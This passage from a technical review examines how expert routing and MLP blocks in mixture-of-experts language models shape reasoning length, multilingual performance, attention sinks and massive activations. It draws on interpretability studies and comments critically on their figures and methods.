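The router scores reflect more than opening phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me". When the probe predicted the label of a whole segment, it reached 0.709 with router scores, compared with 0.624 with input embeddings and 0.566 with word counts. Dropping the first five tokens of each segment lowered the result only from 0.693 to 0.677. The labels are less certain, because they come from one model and the study reports no check against human annotators.

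The experts that the router selects also correlate with behaviour across subjects. Wang and colleagues picked the ten experts most associated with a behaviour on one dataset and used their selection frequency to detect the same behaviour on another. Across datasets from mathematics, code, science and other fields, the AUC averaged 0.768, with behaviours ranging from 0.863 for reflection to 0.631 for execution.

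### Suppressing the planning experts

Wang and colleagues then tried to stop models from repeatedly checking a correct answer. They lowered the scores of certain experts below those of all others in the layer, so that the next-ranked experts replaced them. In tests with four models and four benchmarks, this shortened the output by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppressing the same number of randomly selected experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations.

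This supports the causal claim, and the identity of the experts clearly matters. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen sets, because they were selected by a search on development problems and the random sets were not. But this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the random sets mostly had the opposite effect.

An expert's behaviour label is a poor guide to the effect of suppressing it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing 200 planning experts (of the model's 6,144 experts) shortened the output by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts, the obvious way to reduce checking, lengthened the output by 5%. Suppressing execution experts lengthened it by 52%, and suppressing them more strongly lowered accuracy to 40%.

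Suppressing planning experts does not stop a model from planning either. The researchers took solutions by a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and regenerated the text from 314 points after the first answer. With normal routing, the model next planned to start a new line of argument in 23 cases and to finish in 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it planned to start a new line in 11 cases and to finish in 68. Suppression changed little before the first answer. These experts affect whether the model continues or stops, so "planning" describes their role only loosely.

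### Steering toward English experts and forced paths

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, began by recording which experts models used on translations of the same sentences. Each language had its own routing pattern in the early and late layers, but routing in the middle layers resembled that for English. The more a language's middle-layer routing differed from English, the worse the models did on reading comprehension in that language, with correlations of −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same layer pattern.

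This correlation could have a common cause. A model that understands Bengali well may represent a Bengali sentence much like its English translation, and a linear router sends similar vectors to similar sets of experts. To test whether routing itself matters, Bandarkar and colleagues found the experts that each model used much more for English mathematics or medicine than for general text. They raised these experts' scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages.

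| Model | Mathematics, average accuracy | Medicine, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The averages rose in all six cases, mostly by 1 to 2 points, while similar changes just outside the middle layers lowered performance. The effect on individual languages was erratic, with Swahili mathematics gaining 9.6 points on GPT-OSS-20B, for example, and Thai losing 4.4 on Qwen3. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention and the selection of experts separately for each model.

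The study supports a small causal effect of routing, but it does not show that routing is the main reason models do worse in languages other than English. Qwen3 scored 95.2% on the mathematics problems in English, and the intervention closed less than a tenth of the gap between that score and its scores in other languages.

Changing the routing scores more strongly can have a much more visible effect. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, added a large bonus to the score of one chosen expert per layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In this model, a colon in Python code takes a different path through the experts from a colon in a clock time. When they forced code colons onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the following text rose from 9% to 79%, whereas forcing code colons onto a random path gave 2%.

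Topics were harder to impose than formats. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as probable as a random path did, but their total probability was below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that format changes persist because each digit makes further digits likely. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60%.

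The bonus also gave the chosen expert about 96% of the routing weight, while a top-ranked expert normally gets about 42%. The religion effect persisted when the expert's weight was set to 42% but disappeared at 12.5%. Removing one religion expert that the router had selected without the bonus had no reliable effect specific to religion. Forcing a route can therefore produce a behaviour even if the model does not normally depend on any single expert in that route.

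### An effect that does not follow the information

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) show in *RouteVerify* that router scores can reveal a property, and changing them can alter the output, even when the model does not use the route to carry that property. They asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. In the eight models they probed, the router scores separated correct from faulty steps with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the words alone.

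They then processed one solution using router scores recorded on another. Replacing the scores in all MoE layers moved the verdict toward the other solution's label in all nine models, and moved it further than random noise of the same size did. However, an intervention that only made the model less certain could produce the same pattern. Suppose the verdict is −2 for a correct step and +2 for a faulty one, where positive values mean "incorrect". Reduced certainty might change these to −1 and +1, which moves each verdict toward the other label without conveying anything about correctness.

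A better test is to keep the text fixed and insert router scores from a correct step of a different problem, then from a faulty one. If routes carry information about whether a step is correct, the faulty step's scores should shift the model's verdict further toward "incorrect" than the correct step's scores do.

| What the researchers replaced | Models with a clear difference in the expected direction |
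|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores, all MoE layers | 1 of 9 |
| Combined output of the experts, one layer | 5 of 9 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 of 9 |

The last two rows show that the test can detect a correctness signal when one is present. Router scores might still carry a weak signal, but in six models its largest plausible size was less than 15% of the overall shift caused by the all-layer replacement.

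This fits Ye and colleagues' split of the stream into a control part and a content part, since information about correctness could reach the experts mainly through the content part.

### Does the router pick the best experts?

Even if expert choice affects the output, the router may not choose well. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the models' own correct solutions and checked at each token whether other experts would have given the solution's next token a higher probability. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they compared the router's eight experts with 32 random sets of eight drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts, so each alternative used as much compute as the router's choice.

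They grouped tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave to the actual next token. It was above 90% for confident tokens and at most 50% for fragile ones. These are the results for the last layer:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
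| Probability with the best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The choice of expert hardly matters for confident tokens, but for fragile tokens the best alternative raised the probability by 20 percentage points. The router almost never selected that alternative. The last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE showed gaps of 12 to 25 percentage points.

These gaps overstate how badly the router does. The best of the 33 sets can be identified only after scoring them all against the right answer, and some set will always come out ahead. A random pick would be best 3% of the time and among the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, the router's choice was among the top ten 37% of the time, so it is close to random but not systematically bad. It is rarely the best partly because the alternatives are random variations on it, and the best and worst sets tend to be among those variations.

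Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. With $y$ as the layer's output and $C$ as the prediction loss, the gradient for the score of a selected expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\nabla_y C \cdot (E_j - y),$$

and for every unselected expert it is zero. The prediction loss can therefore adjust the weights among the experts that ran, but it never shows the router what the others would have done. Load balancing does bring in other experts, but only according to average use, not according to whether they would help with a particular token.

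To test whether a router could learn to choose better, they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, to prefer the better sets of experts on difficult tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions and measured how often at least one of $K$ attempts was correct. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of $K$. The researchers treat this as a sign that better routes are attainable rather than as a useful method.

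The error bands cover the randomness of the attempts, but not the choice of problems or a repeat of the training. It is also unclear that the gain came from fixing fragile tokens. On the original solutions, the retrained router picked the best set for 1.9% of them, up from 0.6%, but their average probability fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. (The tokens counted as fragile changed slightly too.)

### Can usage show which experts matter?

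Developers who shrink MoE models often remove the experts that look least important in usage statistics. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they ranked experts by how often they run, their average routing weight when they run, and the size and variability of their activations. At each of 200 tokens, they compared the increase in loss from removing the highest-ranked active expert with the increase from removing the lowest-ranked one.

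Testing four statistics at five layers in each of three models gave 60 comparisons. Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was below 0.23 in every comparison. Because this effect is small and its sign varied from layer to layer, none of the statistics was a reliable guide.

Engmann and colleagues argue that a shortage of data cannot explain this, because the same test found an effect for the routing weight at the individual token in OLMoE's last layer ($d$ = 0.231). This contrast is weak. One usage statistic reached 0.222 in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, but they dismissed it because a second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.036. The OLMoE effect also missed the corrected threshold of 0.01 on that second test, with a p-value of 0.019. Each estimate has a margin of about ±0.14, so the test could have missed weak relationships. The results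 still count against using popularity as a measure of importance. They do not show whether selected experts are better than unselected ones, because the test compared only experts that were running.

The researchers also removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, starting with the highest-weighted. In the six layers they tested, removing seven of the eight at a token lowered the probability of the correct next token by at most 8% on average, except in the last layer, where the drop was 35%. Even there, the typical token was barely affected. A minority of tokens raised the average, and for the worst-affected 5% the probability fell by a factor of 14 or more.

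### Experts that differ but can stand in for one another

The usual explanation for such results is redundancy, meaning that several experts can do the same job. Removing seven of eight experts is not enough to show this, because the residual stream carries the token past the layer anyway, and the layer may contribute little at that position. Replacing experts with other experts is a better test.

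In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router with uniformly random selection in one layer at a time, across the deeper half of each model. Averaged over these layers and five tasks, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This agrees with the competition mathematics study, because choosing at random should reduce accuracy only slightly if the router's choice is about as good as an average alternative on the tokens where the choice matters. However, all the other routers remain intact in this test, and they can respond to the altered stream.

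*HDA-MoE* (2026), a paper on hardware for MoE models, reports a gentler test. Replacing one of the selected experts with one that had just missed selection barely changed the direction of the layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of 0.949 over four models. This average excludes the top-ranked expert, which was harder to replace. Lower-ranked experts have smaller weights, so some of this similarity would be expected whichever expert was substituted.

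A model can swap some of its selected experts for dissimilar ones and still produce a similar output. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by combining the weights of several specialised versions. Merging changed which experts were selected in 27 to 54% of cases. The experts that entered a set had little in common with those that left it, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 even for the most similar pairs. Yet the old and new sets produced similar combined outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98.

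Much of this similarity comes from experts the two sets share. But random sets with the same overlap and weights scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower, so the routers' choices preserve the output better than random ones do. Part of the redundancy comes from how the experts combine, and comparing them one by one would miss it.

The same team scrambled the router scores in merged versions of OLMoE and then restored the original routes. Scrambling one layer caused no consistent loss of accuracy. Restoring the routes recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points on a set of science questions when four layers were scrambled, and 26.6 to 32.8 points when all 16 were.

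Training may create some of the redundancy. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) attributes it mainly to many experts receiving similar tokens. When a balancing loss keeps the choice between experts nearly even, small changes in a token's representation can send it to a different expert. Most of the redundancy appears early in training, when these representations change fastest.

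### A functional decision or a division of capacity?

The effect depends on how much of the route changes. For one token in one layer, the choice among lower-ranked experts is mostly a way to divide capacity. The model needs some trained experts there, but several combinations work. Small models can also train with frozen random routers, which suggests that experts can adapt to an arbitrary division. Exceptions include the last layer on difficult tokens and a few experts whose removal ruins the model.

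Over many layers, the choice of experts changes what the model does. Scrambling every router destroys much of a model's ability, and targeted changes to a small fraction of the experts can shorten its reasoning or turn code into digits. Random changes of the same size do not have these effects, so the effects depend on which experts run. But the RouteVerify result limits what we can infer from them. A set of experts can influence a behaviour without carrying the information that a probe reads from the route, so neither the set's usage nor its label shows what it contributes.

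## Can MLP blocks control where attention looks?

An MLP block's choice of neurons or experts can also affect where later attention heads attend, because those heads use the block's output. But only the heads move information between tokens.

### Neurons that turn a head down

Suppose a neuron with activation $c$ and output weights $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ adds $c\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream at position $t$. A later head computes its query from the changed stream. Leaving normalisation aside, its score for an earlier position $t'$ changes by

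$$c\,(W_Q w_{\mathrm{out}})\cdot k_{t'}$$

before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$. The effect depends on the key $k_{t'}$, which normally varies with the text. The first token is an exception. If every text opens with the same beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), that token can attend only to itself, so its key is the same for every prompt. Researchers can then calculate from the weights alone which neurons raise attention to it.

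Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for every pair of neuron and head in a replication of GPT-2 Medium. With the output weights scaled to length 1, their score for a neuron is

$$w_{\mathrm{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\mathrm{BOS}}.$$

When active, a neuron with a positive score makes the head attend more to the first token, and one with a negative score makes it attend less.

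More attention to the first token (BOS) shrinks a head's output because that token contributes almost nothing. In the median head of this model, the vector that BOS contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Attention weights sum to one, so a larger weight on BOS leaves less for the other tokens. Suppose a head gives equal weights of 1/3 to BOS and two other tokens, and a neuron raises the final BOS score by 3. The weights become about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. The two other tokens still contribute in the same proportion to each other, but the head's output is about a seventh as large.

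To test the prediction, Gurnee and colleagues took neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in that layer for head 0 in layer 5. They deleted its contribution only from that head's input at the current token. Where the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced attention to BOS and made the head's output larger. They call such a neuron an attention deactivation neuron, and they give five more examples of neurons that increase or decrease a head's output.

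The edit reaches only one head, so no other path can explain the change, and this makes it very direct evidence of attention steering. But the measurement covers only the head's output, not the model's prediction, and the examples come from the top of a ranking, so they give little evidence of how common such neurons are. GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, so this kind of steering does not need them.

### How an MLP creates an attention sink

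An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. A common explanation is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one even when no token is relevant, and the sink absorbs the excess.

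Neurons like 3594 adjust how much a head uses the sink. In many current models, MLP blocks also create the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

The process starts in the early attention blocks. The first token can attend only to itself, so each of these blocks applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, which moves its residual stream toward one particular direction. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens developed massive activations when placed first, and the exceptions were mainly rare characters. Full stops and newlines can also develop them later in a text, because early attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself, much as they do at the first position.

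An early MLP then amplifies that direction. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second layer. The gates that matter are wide open for these tokens, so a neuron's activation is roughly the product of its two scores,

$$(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x).$$

Most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and value weights. In the neurons responsible here, the two point along almost the same line, so the product behaves like a square. For coordinate $i$ of the block's output, the result is approximately

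$$\lambda_i\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where $s$ is the trigger direction and $\lambda_i$ the gain. If one token aligns with $s$ ten times as strongly as another, it receives a write a hundred times as large. Only a few coordinates have a large gain, and they nearly all share the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

The spikes persist because the residual stream is a running sum, and blocks in the middle of the network add to those coordinates only values two or three orders of magnitude smaller. In the 31st of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, another MLP cancels the spikes by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

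In between, every attention block normalises the stream before reading it, which makes spiking tokens almost identical. Take two invented streams with four coordinates, (1000, −500, 2, 1) and (1000, −500, −3, 4). Dividing each by its root mean square gives about (1.79, −0.89, 0.004, 0.002) and (1.79, −0.89, −0.005, 0.007). The streams differ only in their last two coordinates, which are now close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between spiking tokens approaches 1 after the amplifying block.

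The MLP produces an input to attention that is nearly the same in every text, so the resulting key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and these heads develop a sink. In the other heads, attention follows the content of the text. Each head's weights determine whether it develops a sink.

### One layer, one channel and one neuron

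Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same abrupt onset in other models. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's values grow several hundredfold in layer 7. The normalisation step before the MLP contributes to this growth because its learned scales are large on the dimensions where the first token already has large values, but most of the growth comes from the MLP. Qwen3-4B has no dedicated start token, so it uses whatever token comes first as its landmark. After layer 7, the direction of that token's residual stream barely changes between inputs or layers.

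Pronounced attention sinks appear in the layers after layer 7, but some sink behaviour is already visible in layer 7 itself, where attention runs before the MLP. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a fixed direction that was present in the residual stream before the MLP amplified it. If so, the MLP strengthens a sink that had already begun to form.

They also tried weakening the landmark by zeroing the dimensions of the first token's input to attention that had the largest normalisation weights, from layer 7 onward. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

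| Share of dimensions masked | Masked only at test time | Masked during fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Partial masking weakened the sinks and raised accuracy slightly, by half a point. Removing the first token's input entirely severely hurt the performance of a model trained with it, but fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. The choice of dimensions also mattered, since masking those with the largest activations, the spikes themselves, substantially lowered performance.

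A simple feature of the input can make the MLP fire. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the amplifying MLP of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 input channels and 8,192 neurons, in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In one example, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. No other channel of the first token reached 2.

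They then fed the MLP random vectors with no linguistic meaning. If they moved the largest value of a vector into channel 894, the output showed massive activations. If they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742, it did not. Their mathematical analysis shows why. As the value $x$ of one channel grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector, a weighted sum of the neurons' output directions. Neuron $j$ has the weight

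$$\alpha_j = W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(j)}\,W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(j)}\,\lVert w_{\mathrm{out}}^{(j)}\rVert,$$

where the first two factors are its gate and value weights on that channel. If the gate weight is negative, the gate closes and $\alpha_j$ is zero. For channel 894, a single neuron, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared weights.

Sun and colleagues treated SiLU as if it passed its input through unchanged, but Mao and colleagues found that this holds approximately in only one of the six models they examined. Under that assumption, the result would be a pure square, which responds equally to strongly positive and strongly negative inputs. With a working gate, the sign of the channel determines which neurons take part. The spike therefore depends on computation selection, because a gate opens for the first token and stays shut or nearly shut for the rest.

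### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, asked whether massive activations in mixtures of experts come from many experts together or from a few. They recorded each expert's largest output value and called an expert a "super expert" if that value was in the top 0.5%, exceeded a tenth of the largest value in the model, and occurred in a layer where massive activations form.

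Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 for the next expert. Expert 68 in layer 1 produces the first large values on the sink token, expert 92 in layer 2 adds to them, and expert 82 in layer 3 brings them to the level that persists through the later layers. The router gives these experts exceptionally high scores for the first token but spreads its scores more evenly for ordinary tokens. The same three qualified as super experts on every dataset tested and in the base model before post-training.

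Su and colleagues then skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activations disappeared. To measure the effect on sinks, they calculated the relative drop in each head's attention to the first token. Averaged over heads, the drop was around 90% or higher across the layers.

Performance also collapsed. The table shows average accuracy on nine tasks and, separately, accuracy on one of them, the mathematics test GSM8K. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers.

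| Model | Super experts removed | Average, intact | Average, removed | Average, control | GSM8K, intact → removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 89.6 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 37.8 → 9.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 | 57.3 → 24.3 |

Performance fell most on long reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on MATH-500 in thinking mode fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1, with 10 of its 15,677 experts removed, fell from 97.6% to 4.0% on the same problems, although its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

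These are some of the few experts whose removal ruins a model. Counting how often the router selects them would not reveal this, because they do their critical work on only one or a few tokens in each text. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in models adapted with learned prompts, which came to depend on rarely used experts that traffic statistics alone would miss.

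The experiment establishes that a few experts in early layers control the sinks of much later heads, but it is less clear that losing the sinks causes the loss of accuracy. Skipping the experts changes everything that later blocks read from the first token, including its value vectors and the inputs to later MLPs. To separate these effects, one could skip the experts, force later heads to use their original attention weights, and measure how much accuracy returns.

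### Sinks without gated MLPs

The evidence so far might suggest that gated MLPs cause sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are across heads.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
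| None (SwiGLU MLPs) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Plain GELU MLPs | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer in place of each MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers in place of all MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Element-wise squashing in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head that reads the current stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
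| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks appeared with every kind of feed-forward block, and the model made only of attention layers had the highest sink ratio. The SwiGLU model had fewer sinks than the one with plain GELU MLPs. Very large activations also appeared in all four designs. SwiGLU and GELU blocks produced them in a single step, whereas the linear and attention-only models built up smaller ones over several layers. Current models therefore usually produce these activations with a gated MLP, which does so efficiently, but neither the gate nor the MLP is required.

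Sinks do not require massive activations either. Adding a second normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation by 86% and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate cut the largest activation further, yet sinks became more common. Heads in that model still concentrated their attention on the first token through some other mechanism.

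The last row of the table shows the reverse case. When the training loss covered only positions with a long context behind them, the largest activation was ten times the usual size, yet sinks were much rarer. So heads attend to a huge write from an MLP only if they have also learned queries that match it. Sun and colleagues conclude that heads mainly use sinks to ignore distant text when nearby words suffice, which is less useful if the model never has to predict from a short context.

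The gated attention result is the most informative about why sinks exist. Each head had a gate that could scale its output according to the current stream. With these gates, sinks and massive activations nearly vanished even though the MLPs were still SwiGLU blocks, and perplexity did not get worse. Gates that ignored the current stream did not have this effect; with one on each head, the sink ratio was 41.3%. These results fit the idea that attending to the first token is a way of switching a head off, as in GPT-2. They also suggest that influence during training runs partly from attention to the MLPs, which learn to write spikes because the heads use them.

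These findings are consistent with the super-expert results. Training from scratch shows which designs can develop sinks and which can do without them, whereas removing experts from a trained model shows what that particular model relies on. Qwen3 relies on three experts for a function that another architecture could perform differently.

### Gated MLPs and early attention

Gates can also affect attention by making MLP blocks write less. Multiplying the gate and value scores amplifies large scores but shrinks small ones. At a score of 0.5, a plain GELU neuron has an activation of about 0.35, while a SwiGLU neuron with gate and value scores of 0.5 has an activation of about 0.16. At scores of 20, the activations are 20 and 400. Early in training, before the weights have aligned with useful features, shrinking should be the main effect.

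Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Learning Less Is More* that heads in the upper half of a model may commit to sharp attention patterns before the lower layers have learned stable features for them to match. In a 20-layer GPT-style model with 270 million parameters and plain GELU MLPs, they temporarily cut the learning rate of the upper query and key matrices to a quarter of its normal value. Final perplexity fell from 26.80 to 26.30, and the model needed 13% fewer training tokens to reach the original loss.

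The upper heads of the unmodified model did settle into attention patterns early. 3% of the way through training, setting their queries and keys to zero raised the model's perplexity by 82.3. In the model with slower learning, the same change raised perplexity by only 0.35.

Slowing the learning of queries and keys brought almost no benefit in a LLaMA-style model, which suggested that something in its design already prevented the problem. To find it, the researchers swapped components one at a time. The slower learning improved the GPT-style model's perplexity by 0.59 points. The improvement was still 0.52 with LLaMA's type of normalisation and 0.39 without bias terms, but it fell to 0.11 with SwiGLU MLPs and 0.05 with GeGLU.

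They then measured the MLP writes and the attention in the upper layers at 3% of training. Higher entropy means attention is spread more evenly.

| MLP type and number of neurons | Typical size of MLP write | Size of attention scores | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, 3,840 | 0.1205 | 1.31 | 0.628 |
| GELU, 2,560 | 0.0938 | 1.15 | 0.675 |
| SwiGLU, 2,560 | 0.0542 | 0.95 | 0.742 |
| GeGLU, 2,560 | 0.0573 | 1.00 | 0.723 |

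SwiGLU reduced the write by 55.0% and GeGLU by 52.4% compared with the standard GELU block, which has about as many parameters. The reductions were 42.2% and 38.9% compared with a GELU block that has the same number of neurons. Attention was less sharp in both gated models.

It is doubtful whether this counts as selection. Zhu and colleagues calculate that at initialisation, before the gates have learned anything, a SwiGLU block's write should have 0.22 times the squared size of a GELU block's, and a GeGLU block's 0.26 times. The square roots, 0.46 and 0.51, are close to the measured ratios of 0.45 and 0.48. Much of the effect may simply come from multiplying small numbers. Testing a plain MLP with its output scaled down to the same size would show whether the gate contributes anything more.

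Directly forcing attention in the upper layers to stay spread out brought only a small improvement, so sharpness is not the whole mechanism either. The component comparison used one pair of small-scale runs for each design. Still, its result is consistent with SwiGLU's lower sink ratio in the 7-billion-parameter models, although the two studies measure different properties at different stages of training.

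### Giving an MLP explicit control over the heads

In *Directional Routing in Transformers*, Taylor (2026) builds the control of attention into the architecture. Each head in a 433-million-parameter model has four learned directions of length 1. In every layer, a small four-layer MLP, separate from the ordinary MLP block, computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction. The model then removes that share of the direction from the head's output:

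$$o'_h = o_h - \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_{h,k}\,(o_h\cdot d_{h,k})\,d_{h,k}.$$

If a head's output is (3, 4) and one direction, (1, 0), has a weight of 0.5, the output becomes (1.5, 4). The MLP controls what the head contributes in this way, but it doesn't change the attention weights.

The trained model depended heavily on this mechanism. Setting all the weights to zero, so that the heads' outputs passed through unaltered, lowered accuracy on an induction task from 93.4% to 0%. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" fell from 4.73 to −6.21, and the logits of the correct answers to seven other factual prompts also fell sharply. Induction accuracy was 92.5% after removing the three heads identified as induction heads and 86.6% after removing a control set of heads, so those three may not have been the heads that mattered most.

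A model trained with a component can be expected to fail without it, so the collapse does not show that the MLP's choices for each text are essential. With every weight fixed at 0.5, the "Paris" logit was still 4.10. On general text, Taylor reports a perplexity of 3,575 with the best fixed weight and 15.0 with the learned weights. He also reports that switching the mechanism off in all layers raised the loss by 3.87, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 720. Switching it off is the same as fixing the weight at 0, so the perplexities of 3,575 and 720 conflict unless they come from different texts or the search for the best fixed weight left out 0.

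Unlike an ordinary MLP block, the controlling MLP reads the average of the residual stream over the whole sequence and makes one decision for all positions. As the formula is written, that average includes later tokens, so during training a position could receive hints about the words it had to predict. This might explain why perplexity was 31 to 56% lower than in a comparison model while accuracy fell on six of seven benchmarks. It would also fit the finding that the mechanism helped most at the first ten positions, where most of the text is still ahead, though Taylor attributes that pattern to the loss of positional information in the average. In a 26-million-parameter model, perplexity was 7.95 with averaging and 9.46 when the MLP made a separate decision for each token, as an ordinary MLP block would.

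## Does changing the MLP move work to or from attention?

An MLP block can affect attention without controlling any particular head, because the two are trained together. If the MLP can do less for each token, the model may learn to do more with its heads. If so, replacing a dense MLP with a mixture of experts would change what attention computes, and an explanation of the heads in one model might not apply to the other.

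### Four MLP designs on three small tasks

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, tested this in single-layer transformers that differed only in the MLP. The four designs were a plain MLP, a gated MLP, a mixture of four plain experts and a mixture of four gated experts. Both mixtures ran one expert per token. All four designs had the same total MLP parameters to within 2%, so each expert was about a quarter as wide as the matching dense block. Smithline and Mascioli trained each design five times on each of three tasks.

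In the first task, "add-7", the model adds 7 to a three-digit number, reading and writing the digits in reverse order. For 593, it reads 3, 9, 5 and must write 0, 0, 6, 0. In modular addition, it adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In the counting task, it reads a sequence of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32 and reports, for each position, how often the symbol there occurs in the sequence.

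Setting the MLP's output to zero after training showed how much the model could still get right with attention alone. The neuron counts are for add-7.

| MLP design | Neurons, total (active per token) | Add-7 | Modular addition | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dense | 256 (256) | 11.9% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| Gated, dense | 170 (170) | 9.7% | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Plain experts | 256 (64) | 44.3% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
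| Gated experts | 168 (42) | 41.7% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

All the intact models solved add-7. Without the MLP, both dense models fell to about chance accuracy per digit, while the models with experts still got more than 40% of the digits right. Gates made little difference to these drops in accuracy.

Direct logit attribution supports the same conclusion as the ablation result. On add-7, attention supplied about 60% of the correct token's logit in the model with plain experts and about 40% in the plain dense model. Unlike the ablation result, these percentages do not depend on how the model behaves when part of it is ablated.

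Sparse experts therefore pushed work into attention. If expert routing were taking over attention's role, the change would have gone in the opposite direction.

The effect was much smaller on modular addition, where chance accuracy is 0.9%. That comparison is also less reliable, because two of the five plain dense models never learned the task.

### What attention takes over in addition

Removing the MLP shows that attention did more of the work, but not how difficult that work was. Most digits in add-7 do not require a carry, so a rule that copied every input digit and wrote 0 for the fourth digit would be right 56% of the time, more than the 44.3% in the table.

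The models with experts did not use that rule alone, because it would always get the ones digit wrong. With plain experts, attention alone got 38% to 56% of the digits right at every position. But adding 7 to a single digit and dropping the carry is still a fixed substitution (0 becomes 7, 1 becomes 8 and so on). An attention head can perform it with its value and output matrices while it moves the digit. Much of the work that shifted to attention could be this kind of substitution.

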